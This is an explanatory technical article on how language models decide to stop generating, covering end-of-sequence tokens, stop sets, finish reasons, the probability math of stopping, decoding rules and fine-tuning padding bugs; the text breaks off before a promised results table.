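# The end-of-sequence token and a language model's decision to stop

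## How a language model's output comes to an end

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can always predict another token, so the process has no built-in end. Developers therefore add a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the program running the model stops generating text. Chat models often use a separate end-of-turn token for the same purpose.

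OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its documentation for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. A user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model writes a line of reasoning, which the user does not normally see, and then the answer, "2 + 2 = 4." The program represents this answer as a sequence of numbers, one per token: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, 200002. The first eight represent the sum and its full stop (17 is the digit 2, so it appears twice). The ninth, which OpenAI calls "return", represents no text and marks the point where the program should stop running the model. The program removes this token before showing the user the answer.

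### The generation loop

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the whole procedure out for mathematicians. Without the notation, it is a loop of four steps:

1. The program gives the model the context, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.
2. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write.
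3. The program picks one token on the basis of those probabilities.
4. The program adds that token to the end of the context and goes back to step 1.

In step 3, the program can either always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Under greedy decoding, the output ends when a stop token is the most probable next token. Sampling can end the output wherever a stop token has a non-negligible probability, so the same prompt can produce outputs of quite different lengths.

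In step 2, the model treats the EOS token like any other token. Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, according to its documentation, *Key Concepts*. All but three are ordinary pieces of text, and those three mark the end of a document, the start of a conversational turn and the end of a turn. On every pass through the loop, the model gives each of the three a probability, just as it does for a comma or the word "the".

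Baptista and his coauthors gave a Qwen model a puzzle about a man who drives from New York to Philadelphia on Monday and back along the same road on Tuesday, and told it to reply only Yes or No. The output had two tokens, "Yes" and the end-of-text token. They used greedy decoding, so the end-of-text token must have had the highest probability in the vocabulary on the model's second pass. When they asked the same model for a step-by-step explanation, it produced a long argument based on the intermediate value theorem.

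So far the EOS token is only a prediction. It ends the output because the surrounding program checks for it after step 3 and leaves the loop. Baptista and colleagues have to add this to their equations as a separate rule: once the context contains an EOS token, all the probability goes to a blank filler token until the sequence reaches its standard length. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, one setting turns off the check, so the model keeps generating after an EOS token. Another setting forbids any stop token until the output has reached a minimum length.

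If the program running a language model doesn't stop at an end-of-text token, the model keeps generating text. This happened by accident in the summer of 2023, when the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for code that dealt with a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* (Carlini, 2023) recounts that the model emitted an end-of-text token partway through and the output continued with text about obesity. Carlini guessed that the program was watching for the token that closes a chat reply, not the one that closes a document. The model had just marked the end of a document, so it went on to an unrelated one.

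The second accident was the reverse of the first. In 2024, users of Meta's Llama 3 complained in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Not stopping after first generation* that the model would not stop replying. The model was ending each reply with its end-of-turn token, but their program did not treat that token as an ending, so the model started another reply and generated another goodbye ("You too! Bye for now!"). One user fixed this by giving the program a longer list of terminators. The list of tokens that the generating program treats as ending the output is called the stop set.

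### Documents, turns and tool calls

Models need more than one stop token because the end of a document is different from the end of a turn in a conversation. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, is trained on documents that developers pack end to end into long sequences. Qwen's developers put an end-of-text token after each document to separate it from the next. A chat model is trained further on conversations, where a token marks the end of each turn. According to Qwen, its models have no EOS token in the strict sense, only an end-of-document token and an end-of-turn token. The setting named "eos" is set to the end-of-turn token because most software expects that setting to have a value.

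*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects the stop sets that developers declare in the configuration files of several model families. The numbers in the table are the tokens' positions in each vocabulary.

| Model family | Stop set of the base model | Stop set of the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | end of text (151643) | end of turn (151645), end of text (151643) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | end of text (128001) | end of text (128001), end of message (128008), end of turn (128009) |
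| Gemma 2 (2B) | end of sequence (1) | end of sequence (1), end of turn (107) |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | end of sequence (1), end of turn (106) | end of sequence (1), end of turn (106) |

A stop set describes the program's behaviour, not the model's. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, only base models generate the end-of-text token, but the chat models' stop sets also include it, presumably as a precaution. The stop sets for both versions of Google's Gemma 3 contain the same two tokens, although only one version was trained in conversation.

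The end-of-message token in the Llama row exists for tool calls. A model cannot run a web search or code itself, so it writes a request and then has to stop so that the program can carry it out and add the result to the context. In Llama 3.1, the end-of-message token marks this pause, while the end-of-turn token means that the model has finished dealing with the user's message. But a tool call ends with the end-of-message token only if the developer's instructions include a line that switches on the code environment; otherwise it ends with the end-of-turn token.

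Other developers use closing tokens differently. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the later Llama 4 ends both tool calls and final answers with the end-of-turn token, as does Qwen3, so the program has to check the text for a tool call. OpenAI's gpt-oss ends tool requests with a "call" token and finished answers with a "return" token, both of which stop the loop. A third token, "end", closes a single message without stopping the loop, and the model uses it to move from its reasoning to its answer. When the program saves a finished answer to the conversation history, it should replace "return" with "end", so on later turns the model's old answers appear in its input with a different closing token from the one it generated.

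More unusually, Gemma 4's output can end on a token that opens something. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* gives an example in which the model writes a tool call and then the token that opens the tool's reply. The output stops there, and the application fills in the reply. Google's *Formatting and best practices* for FunctionGemma, a related model built for tool calls, lists the equivalent token as an extra stop sequence. The opening token ends the output only because the program treats it as a stop token.

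### Four kinds of ending

An output can also end without a stop token. The program may end it when a stop string appears, which is a sequence of ordinary characters chosen by the developer. The output may be truncated at a length limit, or a user or another part of the system may interrupt it. Only an ending by stop token is the model's own, in the sense that the model put probability on ending there and the program drew that token.

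Stop strings slightly blur the distinction between a model ending its output and being cut off. In one example in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documentation, the prompt asks the model to write until it says END, and END is registered as a stop string. The model can then end its output by writing END, which serves as an improvised stop token. More often, the developer chooses a string that is likely to appear just after the useful part of the output, and the model would have kept writing past it.

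Truncation can easily happen by accident. vLLM's default limit is 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words. A truncated output can break off mid-sentence or partway through a tool call, which the program then cannot run. It also doesn't show whether the model was about to stop. The output may be a good answer that needed more room, or it may be a case of runaway generation, where the model keeps writing after the answer is complete. vLLM can check for the repeating patterns typical of runaway generation and end the output early.

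Companies that offer models over the internet report the kind of ending in a small field attached to each response. Anthropic's name for the field is stop_reason and OpenAI's is finish_reason, as tianpan.co's *The finish reason your code never inspects* (2026) points out in a complaint about programmers who ignore it. The values in Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* cut things up differently from Anthropic's:

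| How the output ended | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The model emitted a stop token | end_turn, or tool_use after a tool call | STOP |
| The program matched a stop string | stop_sequence | STOP |
| The output reached a length limit | max_tokens, model_context_window_exceeded | MAX_TOKENS |
| The system intervened | refusal, pause_turn | SAFETY, RECITATION, BLOCKLIST and others |

Google's STOP covers both a natural stopping point and a match with a stop string, so a developer cannot tell from that value alone whether the model ended its own output. Anthropic uses separate values for the two. Its "refusal" value comes from safety classifiers, which are separate systems that screen for prohibited content. A model that declines in its own words and then closes its turn has ended normally, so "end_turn" is the value that fits. Anthropic returns "pause_turn" when its servers have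 run tools for the model up to a set number of rounds, ten by default, and the developer resumes by sending the unfinished turn back.

Neither company's list includes a value for a user pressing a stop button, so the software on the user's side has to record that itself. The agent program in *How to Build a Harness* translates three of Anthropic's values into its own "stop", "length" and "toolUse", and also has two other possible endings, "error" and "aborted".

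A response that stops with "end_turn" may still contain no answer. Anthropic warns developers about empty responses of two or three tokens, in which the model ends its turn at once. These tend to come after a tool result. One cause is a developer's habit of adding a line of text after every tool result. The user then appears to speak after each result, and the model ends its turn to fit the pattern. A new message asking the model to continue may help, but sending the empty response back unchanged does not, because the context still looks like a finished turn.

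### Stopping as the last action

Researchers who train language models often describe generation in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The model is then a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability in each context. The context is the state, and each token is an action. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens written before step $t$, then

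$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),$$

which is the generation loop again: the policy $\pi$ looks at the state $s_t$, and the program draws the next token $y_t$ from the resulting probabilities. One complete output sampled in this way during training is a rollout.

In this description, every ordinary token leads to a new state, one token longer, in which the policy acts again. A stop token is the terminal action and ends the rollout. When a model has several stop tokens, Yang and colleagues suggest treating them as one action, STOP. The stopping probability is then the sum of their probabilities.

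A rollout also ends when it is truncated at a length limit, but truncation is not an action of the policy. Yang and colleagues capped most of their training rollouts at 7,168 tokens and separately tracked the share that reached the cap. Without that measurement, a model that no longer ends its answers can be mistaken for one that has started writing longer answers.

A model stops when it generates the stop token, which is one of a hundred thousand or more tokens in its vocabulary. Training has to raise that token's probability after "2 + 2 = 4." and keep it low after "2 + 2 =". Several kinds of training affect this probability, sometimes unintentionally.

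Stopping is formally an action like any other, since the model draws the end-of-sequence token from the same distribution as every other token. To an onlooker it can seem closer to doing nothing, because the model just doesn't continue. The difference hardly matters when the model is adding numbers. It matters more when the model is working as an agent, with a program that calls it repeatedly and runs its tool calls. If the model has deleted an old file but not yet written the replacement, stopping leaves the user with no file, whereas stopping before the deletion would have been harmless.

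## The probability of stopping at each step

Let $h_t$ be the probability that the model stops at step $t$ of the generation loop, given that it has not stopped earlier. These probabilities determine how long the model's outputs are.

An output has at least $n$ tokens of text if the program draws something other than a stop token $n$ times in a row. The chance of this is $1-h_1$ at the first step, $1-h_2$ at the second, and so on. If $N$ is the number of tokens before the stop token, then

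$$P(N \ge n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t).$$

The output has exactly $n$ tokens if it survives $n$ steps and ends at the next one:

$$P(N = n) = h_{n+1}\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t).$$

The same formulas describe human lifetimes, with $h_t$ as the risk of dying at age $t$ for someone who has reached that age. Statisticians call this risk the hazard.

In the simplest case, $h_t$ is the same at every step. If it is 0.01, the average output has 99 tokens and the median output has 68. The average is higher because a few outputs are very long, with about one in twenty reaching 300 tokens. About one in ten has fewer than ten tokens. The most probable length is zero, although only one output in a hundred is empty, because each additional token multiplies the probability of a length by 0.99.

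Real stopping probabilities vary with the text, and should be close to zero in the middle of a sentence and higher after a full stop. If $h_t$ is zero inside sentences and 0.2 at the end of each one, outputs have five sentences on average and never stop mid-sentence. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) describes an earlier finding that one unit in a translation network counted the words of the source sentence, then counted back down as the translation grew. The probability of the EOS token jumped at about the time the count returned to zero.

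Different outputs also have different stopping probabilities at the same step. To get the length distribution for a collection of outputs, $h_t$ must be the average over those still running at step $t$. This average can fall even if no output becomes less likely to end. Suppose half the outputs have a constant stopping probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.01. The average starts at 0.055 but is about 0.011 after 50 steps, because almost all the outputs in the first group have ended.

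### The chance that the text is complete

Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, derive the stopping probability from the probabilities of whole texts. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the output is exactly the text $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that it begins with $y$, then

$$p(\text{EOS} \mid y) = \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Yes, it is" 30% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Its answer begins with "Yes" 90% of the time, so the probability of stopping after "Yes" is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The probability is 1 after "No", because no other answer begins with "No", and 0 after "Yes, it", because that is never the whole answer.

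The EOS probability is therefore the chance, under the model's distribution, that a text with this beginning ends here. The answer may be wrong or incomplete even when this probability is high. A model trained on texts that end too soon, for example, will assign a high probability to stopping too soon.

The formula also shows why the probability of a whole output has to include the probability of the stop token. In one of Cotterell and colleagues' examples, a model gives "The" a probability of 0.04 as the first word, "best" 0.13 as the second, and EOS 0.22 after that. The probability of the output "The best" is the product of these, about 0.0011. Without the last factor, the product is 0.0052, the probability that an output starts with those two words.

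### Outputs that never end

Anyone who knows the probability of every finite text can use these ratios to calculate the next-token probabilities. The reverse doesn't always work, because next-token probabilities can be valid at every step and still leave some probability for outputs that never end. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. After heads, every later toss is heads. After tails, each step is equally likely to give another tails or end the sequence. The probabilities at every step add up to one, but the sequence has a one-half chance of never ending.

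The coin gets stuck because its stopping probability after heads is zero. But an output can also go on forever when the stopping probability is always positive. Let $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, so that the output ends with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The chance of surviving $n$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)},$$

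which starts at 3/4 and falls towards 1/2 without ever going below it. Half the probability belongs to outputs that never end, although every one of them could have ended at any step.

If the stopping probability falls more slowly, the output can be certain to end. With $h_t = 1/(t+1)$, the chance of continuing past $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Half the outputs are empty, but one in a thousand reaches at least 999 tokens, and the average length is infinite.

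Mathematicians call a model tight if its outputs end with probability one. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give the exact condition. A model is tight if and only if

$$h_t = 1 \text{ for some } t, \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t = \infty,$$

where $h_t$ is the average over all outputs still running at step $t$. The reason is that $1-h$ is close to $e^{-h}$ when $h$ is small, so the chance of surviving $n$ steps behaves roughly like $e^{-(h_1+\cdots+h_n)}$. It goes to zero only if the sum in the exponent grows without limit. The sum of $1/(t+1)$ does, and the sum of $1/(t+1)^2$ doesn't. Some of the terms can even be zero: a model that can end only at every second step, with probability 0.1, is still tight.

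A neural network can fail this test. Du and colleagues construct a tiny recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running state. The state grows by one at each step, so the probability of stopping at step $t$ falls as $1/(e^t+1)$. Counting from $t=0$, the probability that an output ever ends is only about 0.70.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Du and colleagues prove that a transformer is tight, meaning it stops eventually with probability 1, if it has a fixed number of layers and uses the standard softmax function to turn scores into probabilities. The numbers inside such a network stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, and softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the stopping probability can't fall below some fixed positive floor. The proof doesn't cover models with sparse outputs, which can give a token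 zero probability.

This guarantee still allows very long outputs, because the floor may be extremely low. A model with a constant stopping probability of one in a billion is tight, but its outputs average about a billion tokens. The theorem also applies only to the model's own probabilities, which most programs change before they pick a token.

### How the decoding rule changes the decision

A decoding rule picks a token from the model's probabilities. The two simplest rules are greedy decoding and plain sampling, and several kinds of restricted sampling fall between them. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. A temperature below 1 keeps every token but shifts probability toward the more probable ones.

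The table below shows how these rules affect the EOS token at a single step with four possible tokens. In the first case, EOS has a probability of 0.15 and the other tokens have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. In the second, EOS has 0.5 and the others have 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Decoding rule | Chance of stopping when EOS ranks third | Chance of stopping when EOS ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.15 | 0.50 |
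| Temperature 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |

Every row uses the same model. Most of the rules make stopping more likely when EOS ranks first and less likely, or impossible, when it ranks lower. Top-k sampling with $k=3$ slightly raises the chance of stopping in both cases because it excludes a token other than EOS.

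Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the output can't end while any other token is even slightly more probable than EOS. Du and colleagues give an example with a two-letter alphabet. The model always starts with "a". After an "a", it assigns a probability of 0.7 to another "a", 0.2 to "b" and 0.1 to EOS. After a "b", it assigns 0.9 to another "b" and 0.1 to EOS. Sampled outputs have ten letters on average, but greedy decoding writes "a" forever because another "a" is always the most probable next token.

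*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that any decoding rule that drops tokens can produce output that never ends. The proof constructs a network that always ranks EOS last. Plain sampling from this network ends with probability 1, but if a rule removes even the least probable token at each step, the output never ends.

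To find out how often this happens in practice, they trained small recurrent networks on sentences from Wikipedia and had them continue sentences from the first ten tokens. They counted an output as unending if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Plain sampling produced no unending outputs. With greedy decoding, about 12% of outputs were unending for the simpler of two network designs and 1.5% for the other. With top-k and nucleus sampling, the rate was 0.13% or less, even at very restrictive settings.

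The problem was much larger in GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI. Welleck and colleagues trained its smallest version further on Wikipedia text and decoded greedily, and 37.9% of the continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. Some of these might have ended later, but the real continuations were rarely close to that long.

Welleck and colleagues tested two remedies. The first kept EOS among the candidates in top-k and nucleus sampling whatever its rank, which guarantees an ending if the model is tight. The second changed the model so that its stopping probability could only rise from step to step. This eliminated GPT-2's unfinished outputs but raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 27.3.

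Greedy decoding still causes runaway generation in models much newer than GPT-2. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from an American high-school mathematics contest to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. The small model also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

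One explanation for repetition is that a small model may fail to recognise the right next step. Suppose the training texts continue with the right step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four others, it divides the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so greedy decoding picks it. The same choice then comes up again, and each repetition makes the next one more probable, so the response never reaches a point where a stop token would rank first.

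A higher temperature lets the model escape most loops, so the developers of several reasoning models recommend one. Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. Even at temperatures where looping had largely disappeared, the small models still gave longer responses than the model they had learned from, because the underlying errors remained.

### Why the likeliest output is often too short

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but the resulting output may not be the most probable one overall. Methods that are better at finding probable outputs produce ones that are too short, although machine translation researchers long regarded the most probable output as ideal and greedy decoding as a crude way to look for it.

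The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the output grows. Suppose a model gives an empty output a probability of 0.001 and gives each token of a good 20-token sentence a probability of 0.6. The sentence has a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.000037, so the empty output is about 27 times more probable. At 0.6 per token, any sentence of 14 tokens or more is less probable than the empty output. Greedy decoding would not produce the empty output here, because at the first step the end-of-sequence token has a probability of only 0.001, while the first token of the sentence has a probability of 0.6.

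Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often a real translation system gives its highest probability to an empty translation. There are too many possible translations to check each one, but adding a token can only lower a translation's probability. Their program could therefore abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the most probable complete one found so far. With this method, they found the most probable translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. It was empty for 51.8% of them, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens.

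The usual method at the time was beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. With ten partial outputs, it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences and never returned an empty translation. Its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 2.1 for the exact search. The system translated well because beam search often failed to find the most probable translation. A wider beam failed less often, but its translations became too short and their scores fell.

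Engineers had known about this bias towards short outputs for decades. Shi and colleagues quote a 1990 paper on statistical translation that describes the problem. To counter it, translation systems by 2016 commonly added a bonus for each word or divided the logarithm of an output's probability by its length. Dividing by length amounts to comparing outputs by their typical probability per token, so in the example above the sentence (0.6) scores far higher than the empty output (0.001).

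Stahlberg and Byrne tested this correction on about half of their sentences. Exact search without it produced translations that were about a quarter too short. The correction brought them to about the right length and raised their BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4. But ordinary beam search with no correction scored 37.0, so the most probable translation was still not the best one.

Later researchers looked to the model for the cause of empty outputs. Shi and colleagues trained translation systems with a separate EOS token for each possible length, so ending a 20-word sentence and ending an empty one used different tokens. In German-to-English translation, this cut the share of empty outputs under a very wide beam from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also found that label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct token to all the others during training, made empty outputs more common. *Smoothing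 and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that sparse output distributions make them less common.

However, the most probable output can be a bad one even if the model is perfect. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and training data in which one text in a trillion is one of ten bad outputs. A perfect model copies these proportions. Because it has to divide the probability among so many good abstracts, each one gets only about $10^{-30}$, while each bad output gets $10^{-13}$ and is therefore far more probable than any good abstract.

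Yoshida and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They searched for the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts. For LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, that response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. They also searched translation and story models for the most probable output of a given length, and the results were nearly always fluent if that length allowed a full sentence.

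### What matters when the program samples

The most probable output may still be very rare. In the example of the abstracts, the bad outputs are the most probable ones, but sampling would produce one of them only once in a trillion attempts. The German-to-English system that Shi and colleagues studied typically gave the empty translation a probability of less than one in ten thousand. Beam search with a wide beam returned it for half the sentences, but plain sampling would hardly ever have produced it. The empty-translation result therefore matters little for a chat model that generates text by sampling.

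Small errors accumulate during sampling. Yoshida and colleagues describe a model that misspells each word with a probability of 1/10. Its most probable 100-word story has no misspellings, but a sampled story of that length has ten on average. The risk of stopping too soon accumulates in the same way. If the stopping probability is 0.001 at every step of an answer that needs 500 tokens, 39% of the outputs end too soon. For a chain of thought that needs 10,000 tokens, the stopping probability has to average about one in a million per step to keep premature endings to 1%.

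Top-k and nucleus sampling help prevent accidental early stops by removing the EOS token at steps where it has only a tiny probability. They don't help if the model gives EOS a high probability before the answer is complete or a low one afterward.

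## How training on examples teaches a model where to stop

A language model learns when to stop from examples, just as it learns which word comes next. In pretraining, the first stage, the examples are packed documents, followed by sample answers in a much smaller stage called supervised fine-tuning. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the example's next token, then adjusts the model to make that token more probable.

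Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning program, defines it as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the example, including the stop token at the end. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1. It adds about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

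### The stop token's share of the loss

Suppose the example is an answer of $n$ tokens followed by EOS. At each of the first $n$ positions, the model has to give enough probability to continuing and, within that, enough to the right word. Let $h_t$ be the stopping probability, as before, and let $q_t$ be the probability of the right word among the ordinary tokens. The model then gives the right word a probability of $(1-h_t)\,q_t$, and the loss splits into

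$$L = -\log h_{n+1} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log(1-h_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q_t.$$

The last sum concerns only the wording. The other terms add up to the negative logarithm of $h_{n+1}\prod(1-h_t)$, the probability that the output has exactly $n$ tokens. So each example trains the model to stop at one position and to continue at the other $n$.

The answer "2 + 2 = 4." has eight tokens before its stop token. Suppose the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.01 before each of those eight tokens and 0.2 after the full stop. The final position then adds 1.61 to the loss, and the stopping terms at the other eight positions add 0.08 in total. Training adjusts the score that softmax turns into the stop token's probability, $h$. It pushes that score upward with strength $1-h$ at the final position and downward with strength $h$ at every earlier one. In this example, the push is 0.8 upward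 at the end and 0.01 downward at each earlier position. If the model had given the stop token a probability of 0.6 after "2 + 2 =", the downward push there would have been 0.6.

If four training answers begin with "2 + 2 = 4." and three of them end there, these pushes balance at a stopping probability of 0.75, because three upward pushes of 0.25 equal one downward push of 0.75. That probability is the share of texts with this beginning that end here, which is the ratio that Cotterell and colleagues derived. Most contexts never occur twice in the training data, however, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

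When a training program cuts a long example to fit a maximum length, it removes the stop token along with everything else after the cut, so the example teaches the model only to continue. Statisticians call such a record censored, because it shows only that the text was at least this long. Adding a stop token at the cut would be worse, since it would teach the model to stop in the middle of a sentence.

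### Documents first, then answers

In pretraining, the text after each separator belongs to an unrelated document. *Diffusion LLM with Native Variable Generation Lengths*, a 2025 paper, explains why this is useful. It concerns the fine-tuning of a different kind of model but uses the same method, joining unrelated conversations into one sequence with only EOS tokens between them. The model then has to learn that EOS marks a change of subject. Without this packing, it might simply learn to put EOS at the end of a block of text, whatever the text says.

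A base model therefore learns where documents end, which may be a poor guide to where an answer should end. On a web page of quiz questions, a second question usually follows the first answer. A base model that answers one question and then writes another has made a good prediction, but a user who wanted one answer would call it runaway generation.

Supervised fine-tuning supplies the missing examples. Developers usually restrict the loss to the part of each conversation that the model will have to write. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, write this restriction as

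$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if token $i$ belongs to a response and 0 otherwise. The model still receives the tokens with $\delta_i = 0$ as context, but it doesn't learn to predict them. In their experiments, each example contained several solved exercises, such as finding the names in a sentence. Counting all the responses in an example worked better than counting only the last one.

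Whether the model learns to end its turn depends on whether $\delta_i$ is 1 for the closing token. In *Mask Your User Tokens*, Gottesman (2024) prints the label for each token in a short conversation. The end-of-turn token counts towards the loss after each assistant reply but not after a user's message, and the end-of-sequence token that closes the conversation doesn't count either. A model trained this way learns to end its replies with the end-of-turn token and keeps its tendency from pretraining to end documents with a different token.

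### When padding hides the ending

A common mistake in fine-tuning removes the stop token (EOS) from the loss. Training programs process several examples at once in a rectangular table, so they pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, which the loss should ignore. A user in the forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* explains that many models have no padding token because their developers pretrained them on full blocks of text that needed no padding. People who fine-tune these models often use EOS as the filler.

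The mistake happens when training batches are assembled. One of Hugging Face's standard tools for this labels every padding token −100, which makes the loss skip that position. The tool identifies padding by the token's number. If EOS is also the padding token, the genuine EOS at the end of the answer has the same number, so the tool labels it −100 too. For a nine-token example padded to twelve, the loss should skip the last three positions, but it skips the last four.

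This deletes $-\log h_{n+1}$ from the loss but leaves every $-\log(1-h_t)$ in place. Training then lowers the stopping probability at every remaining position and never raises it. The problem doesn't show up in the training loss, which leaves out the one position where the model is going wrong.

In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user traced the problem to this combination of settings. Another user complained that "the model does not shut up". The usual remedy is to use a separate padding token, and an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warned users to choose one. A program can also identify padding by its position in the example, which keeps the real EOS in the loss.

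Leaving all the filler in the loss would do much less harm to an ordinary language model. The model would learn to predict EOS after EOS, but the generating program stops at the first one anyway. Predictions at earlier positions don't use the filler as input, because the model processes text from left to right.

Diffusion language models don't have this protection. They start with a sequence of blank positions and fill them in over several rounds, and the prediction at each position can depend on all the others. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *VoidPadding* that training such a model on EOS filler cuts its answers short. When every position was still blank, the probability of EOS at a given position closely matched the share of training answers that ended before it. Far enough along the sequence, EOS is therefore the most probable token before the model has written anything. Once the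 model has filled the end of the sequence with EOS, those tokens make EOS more probable just before them, so the run of EOS spreads backward into the space for the answer.

LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, solved 28.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems when it could fill 512 token positions in any order. When Liu and colleagues prevented it from producing EOS, its first answer was right 70.7% of the time, though it often then repeated itself. Fine-tuning with a separate filler token raised the score to about 78%. *BackPlay* (2026) describes another fix for the same problem, in which the model has to predict at most the first 16 EOS tokens after each answer.

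The same property makes it possible to predict the length of a diffusion model's response early. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats the probability of padding at each position as the probability that the response will have ended by that position. It uses these probabilities to calculate an expected length, which was close to the final length even before the words were settled.

### Learning to stop can damage longer outputs

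An ordinary language model can use position as a clue to where a text should end. If all the training examples have about 100 tokens, stopping after about 100 tokens works well until someone needs a longer output. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested how such a rule affects the rest of the model's behaviour. They trained pairs of small networks on the same data, one with an EOS token after each example and one without, and compared them on sequences longer than any in training.

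Their first task used strings of round and square brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Wherever a bracket could close, the network passed if it gave the correct type more than 80% of the probability that it gave to closing brackets. Newman and colleagues averaged the results over different distances between the opening and closing bracket, so that the many easy short pairs would not dominate. All the networks scored perfectly at the training lengths. On strings about ten times longer, the scores were:

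| Deepest nesting | Training length | Test length | Trained with EOS | Trained without EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The test didn't involve stopping at all. The networks trained with EOS had become worse at matching brackets.

To find out why, Newman and colleagues looked at the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each token. Plotted in two dimensions, the states formed clusters, one for each combination of brackets still open. In the network trained with EOS, each cluster stretched into a band, which they call a length manifold, with early positions at one end and late positions at the other. Beyond the training length, the states piled up at the ends of the bands or left them entirely, and the network no longer moved correctly from one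 cluster to another.

They argue that the network had to keep track of position to predict EOS. The training data encouraged this, since every string in a set had a similar length. A string could legally end whenever all its brackets were closed, but the network saw EOS only after a long stretch of symbols. The network trained without EOS also showed some banding on long strings, though its predictions suffered less.

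The second task, SCAN, turns commands into actions for an imaginary robot. "Walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". Newman and colleagues trained networks on action sequences up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions. A network can fail by writing the wrong actions or by stopping too soon. To separate these two errors, they used a forced-length evaluation. They blocked EOS so that the network wrote past the end of the correct answer, then cut the output to the correct length and compared it with that answer. The table gives the share of answers that the LSTMs got exactly right.

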